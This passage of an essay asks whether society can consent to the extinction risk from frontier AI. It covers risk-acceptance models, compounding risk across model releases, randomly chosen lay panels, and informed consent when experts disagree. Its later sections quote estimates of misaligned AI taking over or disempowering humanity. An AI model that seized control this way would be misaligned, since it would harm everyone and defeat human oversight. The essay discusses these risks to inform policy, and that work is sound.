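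How long the society should run the AI depends on how quickly additional money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption does a person the same amount of good, the society should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists instead assume a ceiling on how much good money can do. In one standard version of that assumption, the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. In a still more cautious version, it should stop when the total risk reaches 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, it is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, and the society should never start.

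Jones also considers a single risk taken at launch. In the version with the 4 per cent result, people should accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent for fast growth and only about 7 per cent for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit for fast growth rises to 29 per cent. Money soon has diminishing returns, whereas extra years of life directly offset the years that people put at risk. This largely explains why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. Someone who doubts that AI will lengthen lives much should accept a risk closer to Jones's lower figures.

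People disagree in this model too because, as Jones points out, the poor should be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for higher living standards. In the version with the ceiling, if growth raised everyone's consumption by the same proportion, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should want to run the AI even at a 2 per cent yearly risk, while someone who consumes $80,000 should refuse at 1 per cent. The poorer person could change her answer after a pay rise, even if the AI were no safer.

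By this reasoning, the heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, since they are very rich and mostly not old. Bostrom mentions that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence.

### Two per cent at a time

It is also possible to skip the modelling and name a number. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, did this in 2023 with what he calls his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, thought it might be as high as 2 per cent. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger, which is a separate matter. (When he did estimate the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, he also arrived at about 2 per cent.)

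Häggström describes the Faust parameter more broadly, as the level of risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. A person could easily accept a 2 per cent risk for one of these bargains and refuse it for the other, so a figure means little without a description of the benefit expected in return. Häggström declines to give his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

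He also warns against applying the parameter to one model at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 per cent after ten releases and less than half after 35. Four companies each releasing two models a year would reach 35 releases in less than four and a half years. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 per cent, the risk from each release could be only about one in 1,700.

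This arithmetic treats the risk from each release as independent. If the danger depends on something the models share, such as whether their training method works, surviving the early releases is some evidence that later ones are safe, and the total risk is lower. But that evidence is limited because the later models are also more capable.

A person who agreed to all 35 releases might have had a good reason each time, since the risks she had already survived no longer counted. But she would not have agreed to the whole programme, which was more likely than not to kill her. A doctor who planned 35 doses of a drug, each with a 2 per cent chance of killing the patient, would have to tell her about the whole course before giving the first dose. The benefits should also be considered across the whole programme. If the first 2 per cent risk brings the answers to humanity's greatest questions, the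 next release has to offer something else equally valuable.

### The surgeon still has to ask

Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises the question of consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complained in 2026 that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and called the omission shockingly elitist. Häggström is right that Bostrom never discusses whether anyone has to agree, though Bostrom does consider how a launch would affect the old and the young and lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

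In his own example, the patient decides whether to have the bypass, however strongly the surgeon recommends it. With frontier AI, the company would both calculate whether the risk is worth taking and impose it on everyone, including people who feel well and did not seek treatment.

Häggström's other main objection is that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He cares about future generations, for example, and Bostrom's calculation leaves them out. Häggström guesses that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, she would not say 95 per cent, or 20, or even 1, and would more likely find the question absurd. He offers no survey to support this. Bostrom does allow for some preferences, including risk aversion and love of one's family, but not for a wish that humanity continue after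 everyone now alive has died.

Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work. Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and fears that politicians will use the results to guide policy. Working out what follows from one moral view is legitimate, but the paper's opening statement that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette" isn't limited to that view, and readers may well take it as a judgment about AI in general.

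A defender of the calculation could say that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the risk if they thought more clearly. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose paternalism in every case, but he objects to a version in which people face a 95 per cent risk of all being killed for the chance of radically longer lives. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but does not ask for everyone's.

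### What only the patient knows

Each of these models calculates how much risk a person would accept, which is a form of hypothetical consent. The result depends heavily on the person's values, which only she can supply.

Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. A thirty-year-old who holds this view and expects to reach seventy anyway has little to gain from a lifespan of 1,400 years. Only the hope of a better life could give her a reason to accept any risk of extinction. Bostrom thinks the view is probably a mistake, and that people hold it because they associate old age with pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He may be right, and it would be fair to put that argument to her, but not to impose the risk on her if she still disagrees, just as a surgeon who thinks a patient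 undervalues her remaining years may try to persuade her but may not operate without her consent.

The calculations are still useful to someone deciding for herself, as a surgeon's survival figures are. She can see from them that it isn't necessarily reckless to want AI soon or timid to refuse a 30 per cent risk. They are less useful for deciding on her behalf, because other people are poor judges of what she would trade. Bostrom himself cites a 1998 study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for the patients consistently underestimated this reluctance, and when researchers asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

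## Whether a random sample can agree on behalf of everyone

The people who made decisions for those hospital patients had to guess what the patients would give up for better health. Members of a lay panel can answer for themselves, and if a lottery picks them, their answers are evidence of what other people would say. Some supporters of panels also treat the panel's agreement as everyone's agreement. That is a separate claim, because a panel might show exactly what the public would decide and still have no right to decide for them.

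### What 150 people can show

A random sample of 150 people is large enough to estimate what most of the world's eight billion people think. The accuracy of a random sample depends on how many people are in it and hardly at all on the size of the population, so 150 people are as good a sample of the world as of Belgium. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error that covers 19 samples out of 20 is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the sample size. For 150 people, this is 8 percentage points. If 60 per cent of the public would accept a risk, then on 19 panels out of 20, between 52 and 68 per cent of the members would accept it.

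A panel of this size will therefore usually reach the same majority view as the public unless opinion is close. If the public would split 60 to 40 in favour, only about one panel in 200 would have a majority against. At 55 to 45 about one in ten would, and at 51 to 49 more than one in three. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point takes about 9,600 people, which is feasible for a survey but not for a discussion.

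A panel is much worse at showing that everyone agrees, because it easily misses small groups. A perfectly random world panel of 150 people would have an 86 per cent chance (0.999¹⁵⁰) of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of humanity, or some eight million people. It would include nobody from Chad about two times in three. Even if all 150 members voted yes, it would not be very surprising if 2 per cent of the population, or 160 million people, objected. If only one person on Earth objected, the chance of her being on the panel would be about one in 53 million.

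Whether 150 people are enough depends on what kind of agreement a company needs. A panel of that size can reasonably test for the majority support that Häggström asks for. If each person holds a veto, the company would have to ask everyone. In either case, a panel represents at most the population it was drawn from.

### People who turn down the invitation

All these figures assume that everyone invited takes part. In late 2019 the organisers of Climate Assembly UK, a panel on how Britain should cut its emissions, wrote to 30,000 households. Only 1,748 people volunteered, or one for every 17 letters, and the organisers chose 110 of them in a second draw.

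Suppose that half the public would accept a certain risk from AI, and that 8 per cent of these people volunteer for a panel, compared with 4 per cent of everyone else. Overall, 6 per cent volunteer, about the same as in Britain, but two thirds of the volunteers would accept the risk. The volunteers therefore overstate public acceptance by 17 points, twice the margin of error for a panel of 150, and sending more invitations would not reduce the gap.

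Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, worry about who would agree to serve on randomly selected bodies that make binding decisions and can face penalties for bad ones. Those who agree may be less averse to risk, fonder of fame and more confident of their own influence than people of the same age and sex who refuse. They concede that only experiments could show how large these differences are. A decision about whether to accept a risk of death would be especially sensitive to this bias.

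Organisers can partly correct for people declining to take part. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how worried they were about climate change and matched the panel to the public on that as well. A panel on AI could do the same with attitudes to risk, but the organisers would be relying on a survey that some people had also declined to answer.

Paying people well should also help. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who wants to replace elected legislatures with randomly selected ones, would pay members at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if they already earn more. According to a review of his book *Lottocracy* in Boston Review, money won't help somebody whose small business would close in her absence, or whose brother needs her nearby. Guerrero proposes three-year terms, so a panel that met for a few weekends would presumably lose fewer people. Compulsory service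 would remove the problem, but Guerrero doubts that anyone can force people to take part in good faith, and Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict freedom too much. It would also seem to conflict with the aim of respecting consent.

### What the hearings change

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the Deliberative Poll. Organisers survey a random sample, bring its members together to question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. Opinions often change a good deal. Fishkin believes that the second survey represents "the considered judgments of the people", whereas ordinary polls record what people think about questions they may have barely considered. If he is right, such a panel could supply the understanding that informed consent requires and that most people have no time to acquire.

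The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017) that deliberation undermines a panel's claim to stand for the public. The panel's opinions mirror the population's at the start, but evidence and discussion change them, and the more they change, the less the panel resembles the people who didn't take part. She cites the political scientist John Parkinson's observation that panellists come to resemble experts more than ordinary citizens. If the panel ends up disagreeing with the public, Lafont thinks presenting its view as the voice of the people is a kind of usurpation.

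She is right about what the public thinks. But Fishkin can reply that he is describing what people would think if they had all been through the same hearings. This makes a panel's verdict a form of hypothetical consent, with the advantage that the result comes from real people instead of being imagined.

The result still depends on the quality of the hearings. Organisers could test them by drawing two random panels and letting different people choose the speakers for each. If both panels approved a project, that would be fairly good evidence that an informed majority of the public would too. If they reached opposite conclusions, what the public would decide might depend on which hearings it attended.

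### Resemblance and authorisation

Much of the modern discussion of whether a panel could bind anyone starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the four meanings of "representation" that Pitkin identified. A representative may resemble the people she represents, symbolise them, act in their interests, or hold her position under a formal arrangement. That arrangement covers how she is authorised and how people can hold her accountable, by punishing her or making her answer to them.

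A lay panel resembles the public closely, but resemblance does not give it the right to act on the public's behalf. Pitkin (1964) describes Thomas Hobbes's view that a person represents others only insofar as they have given him the right to act for them, and that they are then bound by what he does and responsible for it. Pitkin considered this account incomplete, partly because it provides no way to judge whether a representative does the job well. Still, it explains how one person's signature can bind another, which resemblance does not.

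The philosopher Philip Pettit has tried to accommodate both ideas. He calls elected politicians "responsive" representatives, because they are supposed to adjust to what their constituents think. Members of a random panel are "indicative" representatives, who need not adjust to anybody because they are typical of the population and their views indicate what other people would think. *"Representation and Randomness," Part One* (2010), a post on a blog about sortition, reports that Pettit still requires authorisation, so that a passer-by who happens to resemble you doesn't count as your representative. Since nobody chooses the members of a random panel, he suggests that people can authorise the lottery instead.

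The post objects that most people have never authorised anything about their political system, so Pettit would have to rely on tacit consent. It concludes that no theory of legitimate representation should require authorisation. Dropping the requirement may be sensible for government in general, since otherwise hardly any government would be legitimate. But it can't be dropped so easily when a panel is said to have consented for other people, because without authorisation, or some special relationship like a parent's, proxy consent is hard to tell apart from a decision that some people impose on others.

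### Trusting a majority of strangers

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont raises a further objection, which would apply even if a panel still perfectly mirrored the public. She accepts that citizens must often let others decide, and objects only to what she calls blind deference, in which a person has no reason to expect the decisions to match those she would make herself with the same information. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can follow its advice without studying the subject, because she knows what Oxfam stands for. She can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite.

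Suppose that members of a representative panel hear the same evidence about a risk, and 90 vote to accept it while 60 vote to refuse it. Lafont thinks an outsider has no more reason to believe that the 90 share her values than that the 60 do. The outsider could read the arguments and agree with the majority, but then she would be trusting her own judgement and not the panel's.

This seems too strong. If 60 per cent of a random panel accept a risk, an outsider with no reason to think herself unusual should think it somewhat more likely than not that she would have accepted it too. The political theorist Robert Goodin put to Lafont the similar case of a citizen who supports majority rule because a mathematical proof shows that, under certain conditions, it lets her get her way most often. Lafont agreed that this citizen would not be deferring blindly.

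But people know things about themselves. A very cautious man has good reason to expect that he would have been among the 60. Even if someone has no idea whether she would have agreed, a 60 per cent chance that she would have is a poor reason to risk her life without asking her.

Lafont's main concern is self-government, which requires more than obeying good decisions. She gives the example of a majority that favours editing the genes of human embryos. A citizen may think the majority is probably right, but she can't make its view her own without knowing its reasons. The majority might think the procedure is harmless, or that it is dangerous but worth the risk to some individuals for the sake of others, and these reasons have very different implications for the citizen's other beliefs. The same is true of a panel that approves an AI system. Its members might think that the danger is negligible,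 or that a 5 per cent chance of extinction is worth accepting to cure cancer, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the vote alone.

Courts are a difficult case for Lafont's argument, since a few judges can bind a whole country without resembling it. She defends courts on the grounds that any citizen may bring a case, that courts must give reasons, and that the losing side can use those reasons to challenge the ruling later. A panel could also publish its reasons, so the difference is smaller than she suggests. But the losing side can't challenge a decision later if it has killed them.

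### The case for rule by lot

Parkinson, in *The legitimation of deliberative democracy*, asks how a discussion can be legitimate for people who took no part in it, since they will always greatly outnumber the participants. Parkinson (2003), in *Legitimacy problems in deliberative democracy*, starts from the classic account, in which a decision is legitimate to the extent that everyone subject to it has taken part in real deliberation and agreed to it. Including everyone in a decision that affects the whole world would take some 53 million panels of 150 people.

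Advocates of sortition reply that the people left out had the same chance of being chosen as those selected. Hélène Landemore, whose plan for a global assembly on AI came up earlier, argues that this makes a lottery at least as democratic as an election, which favours people who are rich or know how to attract attention. She also thinks a group with varied experience reasons better than a more uniform group of able people. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she accepts that representatives chosen by lottery still need authority and proposes that a majority vote could give it to the institution they serve in.

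Guerrero's proposal is more radical. According to Boston Review, he would replace the American Congress with twenty legislatures, each made up of 450 people chosen by lot and responsible for one subject, such as water quality. He argues that voters know too little to tell whether politicians are solving their problems, which leaves politicians free to serve the rich and powerful. Members would hear from experts, campaigners and affected people before voting, and he expects them to make better policy.

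The reviewer points out that about 99.997 per cent of citizens would have no direct influence on policy at any given time. He imagines a lottery that picks legislators at age eighteen and keeps them in office for life. Everyone would have an equal chance of ruling, yet the result hardly seems more democratic than rule by experts. A single world panel is fairly similar for the people it leaves out, since each had about a one-in-53-million chance of a seat and may never get another chance.

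Landa and Pevnick criticize the incentives of panel members. A politician who wants another term has to avoid enraging a majority of voters, but a panel member cannot stand for re-election. The best way for her to profit from being selected may be to help an industry that will later offer her a job. Nobody needs to propose a bribe if the industry is known for hiring former members. Longer terms would give members more time to learn the subject and make them less dependent on officials, but would also give lobbyists more time to influence them.

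Landa and Pevnick think the good record of existing panels is weak evidence that panels can resist corruption, because most of them could only advise. British Columbia's assembly on its voting system had more influence, but its subject created no obvious winners and losers. If a panel of 150 people had the final say over a frontier AI system, a company with tens of billions of dollars at stake would need only 76 votes. Secret ballots, short terms and a ban on working in the industry afterwards would make those votes harder to buy, but Landa and Pevnick doubt that such rules can prevent all corruption. They conclude that random panels should inform the people who decide, rather than decide themselves.

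### Attorneys, parliaments and juries

Defenders of panels often appeal to arrangements in which societies already let some people make binding decisions for others. These arrangements differ in who authorises the decision-makers and whether anyone can remove them.

| Who decides | Who gave them authority | Who can remove them or undo the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of a power of attorney | The person they act for, while she was competent | She can, while she remains competent; later, a court |
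| Elected parliament | Voters, under a constitution | Voters at the next election; a later parliament can repeal the law |
| Trial jury | The law, not the defendant | A judge can dismiss a juror; an appeal court can overturn a conviction |
| Lay panel on frontier AI | Whatever law or sponsor created it | Voters cannot; a parliament might be able to, if it acts before the launch |

Only the first row is a clear case of proxy consent. If a woman signs a power of attorney that covers her house and the attorney sells it, she has agreed to the sale through him. He still can't sell her neighbour's house, even if she is typical of the people on her street.

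A parliament can make a risk lawful for everyone, but, as with any majority vote, the people on the losing side have not consented to it.

Jurors don't consent on a defendant's behalf, although they too are ordinary people chosen largely by chance, and in some places they can send him to his death. They decide whether he broke the law, and if they are right, his own conduct made him liable to punishment. People exposed to frontier AI have done nothing to make themselves liable to a risk of death. Juries are also not meant to mirror the public. As Lafont notes, courts exclude potential jurors who seem biased because they want an impartial verdict more than a representative one.

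The jury shows that people will let randomly chosen citizens make very serious decisions when the law defines their task and other institutions can correct their mistakes. If a panel approves a dangerous system, its mistakes are harder to correct because the correction has to come before the launch.

### Asking everyone before or after

The most direct solution is for people to authorise the panel in advance. A government could hold a referendum on a law that would let a randomly chosen panel decide whether companies may build systems above a certain level of capability. Everyone who voted for the law would have given the panel authority to decide for them, much as if they had signed a power of attorney.

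The political theorist Jane Mansbridge suggested that deference isn't blind if people have authorised an institution and can withdraw that authority. Lafont disagrees, because citizens who freely hand all political decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can change their minds later. Her objection is fair as a point about democracy but weaker against a claim about consent, because people can validly agree to let somebody else decide without knowing what the decision will be. Lafont accepts that a person can consent to defer blindly and may even benefit from it.

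A larger difficulty is that the referendum would authorise the panel only on behalf of those who voted for it. If 70 per cent of the electorate voted and 60 per cent of them said yes, 42 per cent of the electorate would have authorised the panel. The rest, along with children and everyone abroad, would be subject to a panel they had not authorised, like people who lose any other vote. The right to withdraw authority would also be of little use if a company could launch its system on the day the panel approved it. The law would need to impose a waiting period long enough for citizens to stop the launch if they thought the panel had decided wrongly.

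The alternative is to let the panel report first and then ask the public to ratify its decision. In ordinary business, a person can ratify a deal that someone made in her name without permission, as long as she knows the important facts. For an extinction-level risk, the public would have to ratify the panel's decision before the launch.

Lafont describes a dilemma in putting a panel's recommendation to a popular vote. If voters haven't followed the panel's work, they will vote on the same uninformed opinions that the hearings were supposed to improve, and the panel will have achieved little. If they copy its recommendation, their votes increase the count but add no further judgement. She imagines a proposal with 65 per cent support that wins 80 per cent of the vote because people with no opinion follow the panel, which misleadingly suggests overwhelming agreement.

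One solution is for the panel to explain its reasons to the public, including those of the members who voted no. Voters could then use the panel's work to make up their own minds. Lafont recommends something close to this. The process is slow, but she argues that its results last longer, because a decision that only a panel understands remains open to backlash. Pettit had proposed that a commission representing both experts and the public oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit a horrific crime to demand harsher penalties. Lafont replies that Europeans are protected from a return of the death penalty because most of them have firmly decided against it.

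A panel followed by a referendum could produce informed consent from everyone who studied the arguments and voted yes. But those voters would be consenting for themselves, and the panel would only have advised them.

### Larger majorities and more panels

Requiring two thirds of the panel to agree reduces the risk that chance decides the outcome. If the public is evenly divided, a random panel of 150 has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching the 100 votes needed. If 70 per cent of the public would approve, the panel will reach 100 votes about five times in six. The drawback is that a project with 60 per cent support would pass only about one time in 17.

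However, requiring a larger majority doesn't correct for a skewed panel. In the earlier example, where people who accept the risk were twice as likely to volunteer, an evenly divided public would produce a panel with a two-thirds majority for accepting the risk about half the time.

A unanimity rule would come closest to respecting individual vetoes. If 5 per cent of the public would refuse, the chance that all 150 panel members say yes is about one in 2,200, and even if only 1 per cent would refuse, it is 22 per cent. Requiring unanimity would therefore bring back most of the paralysis that troubled Hansson, and people outside the panel would still not have agreed.

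If 45 per cent of the public would approve a project, one panel has about a one-in-ten chance of approving it by mistake, and three independent panels have about a one-in-1,000 chance of all doing so. But if all three use the same invitation letter and briefing, they will probably share a bias. Organisers would learn more by recruiting each panel differently and letting rival experts run the hearings. Extra panels make little difference for small minorities. A group that makes up 0.1 per cent of humanity would still be missing from all three panels 64 per cent of the time.

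### A no that decides and a yes that doesn't

A panel could also have the power to stop a project but not to approve one alone. If it agreed to a project, the company would still need a law, a referendum or whatever else the risk required. Similarly, in a legislature with two equal chambers, either chamber can block a bill but neither can pass one alone.

The arithmetic supports this asymmetry only if everyone must agree. In that case, a single refusal on the panel proves that agreement is not universal, but 150 acceptances cannot prove that it is. If a majority is enough, a panel's refusal is no better evidence of public opinion than its approval.

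The better argument is that a company that is wrongly refused can come back with a safer system or stronger evidence, whereas after a mistaken approval there may be nobody left to reconsider. There is also an ordinary moral difference between imposing a risk on people and leaving them alone.

Delaying frontier AI also harms people, such as patients it might have cured, and they no more authorised the panel to refuse for them than others authorised it to accept. A panel therefore needs authority to refuse as well, but this kind of authority is more familiar. Legislatures routinely forbid dangerous activities without the consent of everyone who might have benefited, as when they keep untested drugs off the market. They could give a panel the same power without pretending that it had consented on anyone's behalf.

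This arrangement also avoids much of Lafont's criticism. She opposes panels that connect directly to the political system and bypass the public, and a panel whose approval still had to go to a referendum would not do that. She accepts a panel that would screen citizens' proposals before they reached parliament, even though the proposals it rejected would go no further. The company would also have less reason to bribe the panel's members, since buying their votes would not be enough to secure a launch, though a rival might now pay them to refuse.

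A company could still get approval by luck if it asked such panels repeatedly. If the public would refuse a project by 55 to 45 and a fresh panel considered it each time, the company would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one yes in ten attempts. The law would therefore have to limit how soon a company could try again and require it to show what it had changed since the last refusal.

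## Informed agreement when experts disagree about the probability

A lay panel deciding whether to accept a frontier AI system would need to know how likely the system is to kill everyone, but experts disagree widely. Some put the chance of extinction from AI near one in two, and others below one in 1,000. Medicine has rules about what people must know before they agree to a risk, and some of those rules cover disagreement among doctors.

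### What a patient has to know

*Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) lists five commonly recognised elements of informed consent: competence, disclosure of the relevant facts by the doctor, understanding, freedom to refuse, and a decision by the patient. On a demanding view, the patient must authorise the treatment, not just sign the form correctly.

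Organisers of a lay panel could satisfy most of these requirements for the members themselves, though ensuring that members understand the risk would take some work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who finds that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent and worked for similar patients. Organisers could ask each member to describe the danger in her own words before the vote, and hold another session if many could not.

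Voluntary consent is harder to achieve, because a panel member who votes no still faces the risk if the others outvote her. Spruit and colleagues observe that reflection cannot make up for having no alternatives.

Under a 1985 ruling, British doctors could, roughly, keep quiet about a risk if a responsible body of other doctors would have done the same. The Supreme Court abandoned this rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small and most women who knew of the problem would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with cerebral palsy.

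The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and that bombarding a patient with technical information does not fulfil the doctor's duty.

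The ruling on doctors does not bind AI companies, but its reasoning is relevant to them. The chance of the worst injury in Montgomery's case was less than one in 1,000, which is about what many sceptics say about extinction from AI. A reasonable person would surely attach significance to a one-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies. A company that followed the *Montgomery* standard could not justify silence by saying that many respectable experts consider the danger negligible, because the court rejected that kind of defence.

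The duty to mention alternatives is weaker. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that doctors need not mention a treatment they judge unreasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. If AI companies had the same discretion, they could decide that a ten-year pause was unrealistic and never mention it to the panel.

### Trials that depend on disagreement

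In many clinical trials, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, which seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best treatment. In "Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research" (1987), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed that a trial can go ahead if experts as a body honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if an individual doctor prefers one. He called this state of disagreement clinical equipoise. Whichever treatment a patient gets, some respectable experts would have recommended it.

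Equipoise is disagreement among experts about which option is better for the patient. Experts could disagree enormously about the danger of AI and still agree about which option is better for the people exposed, so their division over the danger doesn't show that going ahead is no worse than running a trial, as a defender of frontier AI might argue. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent may still prefer to wait ten years for safer systems, and someone who puts it at 20 per cent may prefer to go ahead, as the old woman in the earlier life-expectancy example would. Establishing equipoise would require asking experts whether launching a system is better for the people exposed than not launching it.

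Freedman also required that a trial be designed to settle the disagreement. An AI launch could help to settle disagreement about its risk only if everyone survived, and even then the evidence would be weak. Someone who initially thought a risk of 0.1 per cent and a risk of 20 per cent equally likely should be only about 56 per cent confident in the lower figure after a safe launch, because survival was likely either way.

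A trial also exposes a limited number of people, and a monitoring committee can stop it early. Even with these safeguards, researchers normally need both equipoise, meaning honest disagreement among experts, and the consent of each participant. Disagreement among AI experts could at most satisfy the first condition.

### Different numbers for different questions

The public argument over these probabilities grew much louder in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios also gave Geoffrey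 Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for extinction, and an estimate from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He gives no date, but thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He says he is not claiming precision and that the figure reflects several unresolved basic disputes.

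Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave at least three estimates of the risk from misaligned AI in November. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him telling a lecture audience that there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop them living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or had suffered collateral damage. He also said that developing AI as fast as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

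Christiano's three estimates do not necessarily contradict each other, since they concern different outcomes and conditions. None of them is an estimate of the probability of extinction, because some or all people might survive a takeover.

Many sceptics offer no number. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) the chance was "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing. The science writer Philip Ball thinks arguing about probabilities concedes too much. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else and that critics should challenge the framing. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has rated extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid.

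Surveys at least put the same question to everyone. In the newest large one, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting events) about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. In the institute's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI remains only a capable assistant in 2030. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by then, the median expert's estimates are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

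Extinction would also count as a catastrophe under this definition, so the median expert's estimate of the probability of extinction by 2050 should be at most 5 per cent, even with rapid progress. Hubinger's estimate was more than twice that for a much shorter period.

An older survey shows how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others only about cases in which this happens because humans lose control of AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Those cases are a subset of the ones in the first question and cannot be more probable, so at least some of these answers were not careful calculations.

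A panel deciding whether to approve a system needs one estimate of the chance of extinction if it approves and another if it refuses. Irving's 50 per cent already includes some guess about whether governments will slow AI down. If the panel could slow it down, that guess would partly be about how the panel will vote.

### An average that nobody believes

Suppose half the experts tell a panel the risk is 0.1 per cent and the other half say 20 per cent. These figures are realistic. For a 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The sceptical group's median was 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other, even after long discussion.

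Averaging estimates of 0.1 and 20 per cent gives 10.05 per cent, a figure that no expert holds. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the odds and take the square root, which turns odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 4 into about 1 to 63, or 1.6 per cent. A panel that had set its limit at 2 per cent would refuse the system under the first method and approve it under the second.

The ordinary average is still the right figure for some purposes. If a member thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, her own chance of dying in a single launch is 10.05 per cent, as it would be if a coin toss decided which of two lotteries she had to enter. If she is 90 per cent confident in the sceptics, her chance is about 2 per cent. That is about twenty times the sceptics' figure, and almost all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance she gives the other group of being right.

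But a panel that hears only the average will miss how much it might gain by waiting. If further research could show which group was right, and the company launched only if the sceptics were, the risk would fall from 10.05 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The launch would be delayed, and there would be an even chance that it never happened. If every expert had said 10 per cent, there would be no such disagreement for research to settle.

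Research may not settle the disagreement in time. Irving expects the basic disputes to remain open until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. In the 2024 study, participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

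The average is also misleading for a series of releases like the one Häggström described. Ten releases that each carried an independent 10.05 per cent risk would leave a 35 per cent chance of survival. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 0.1 per cent for every release or 20 per cent for every release, the chance of surviving all ten is 55 per cent.

Giving the panel a range, such as "between 0.1 and 20 per cent", avoids inventing a consensus. However, members might assume that the truth is probably in the middle, although no expert in this example puts it there. It would be better to tell them how many experts gave each answer and what each answer was conditional on.

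### Hearing the arguments

Members could also judge the reasons behind the numbers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who started reading about AI that year, describes the debate as layers of arguments. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to people when they first think about the subject, the next holds the common replies, the one after that holds replies to those replies, and so on. Gowers admits that until recently his own arguments came from the bottom layer, such as the argument that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone.

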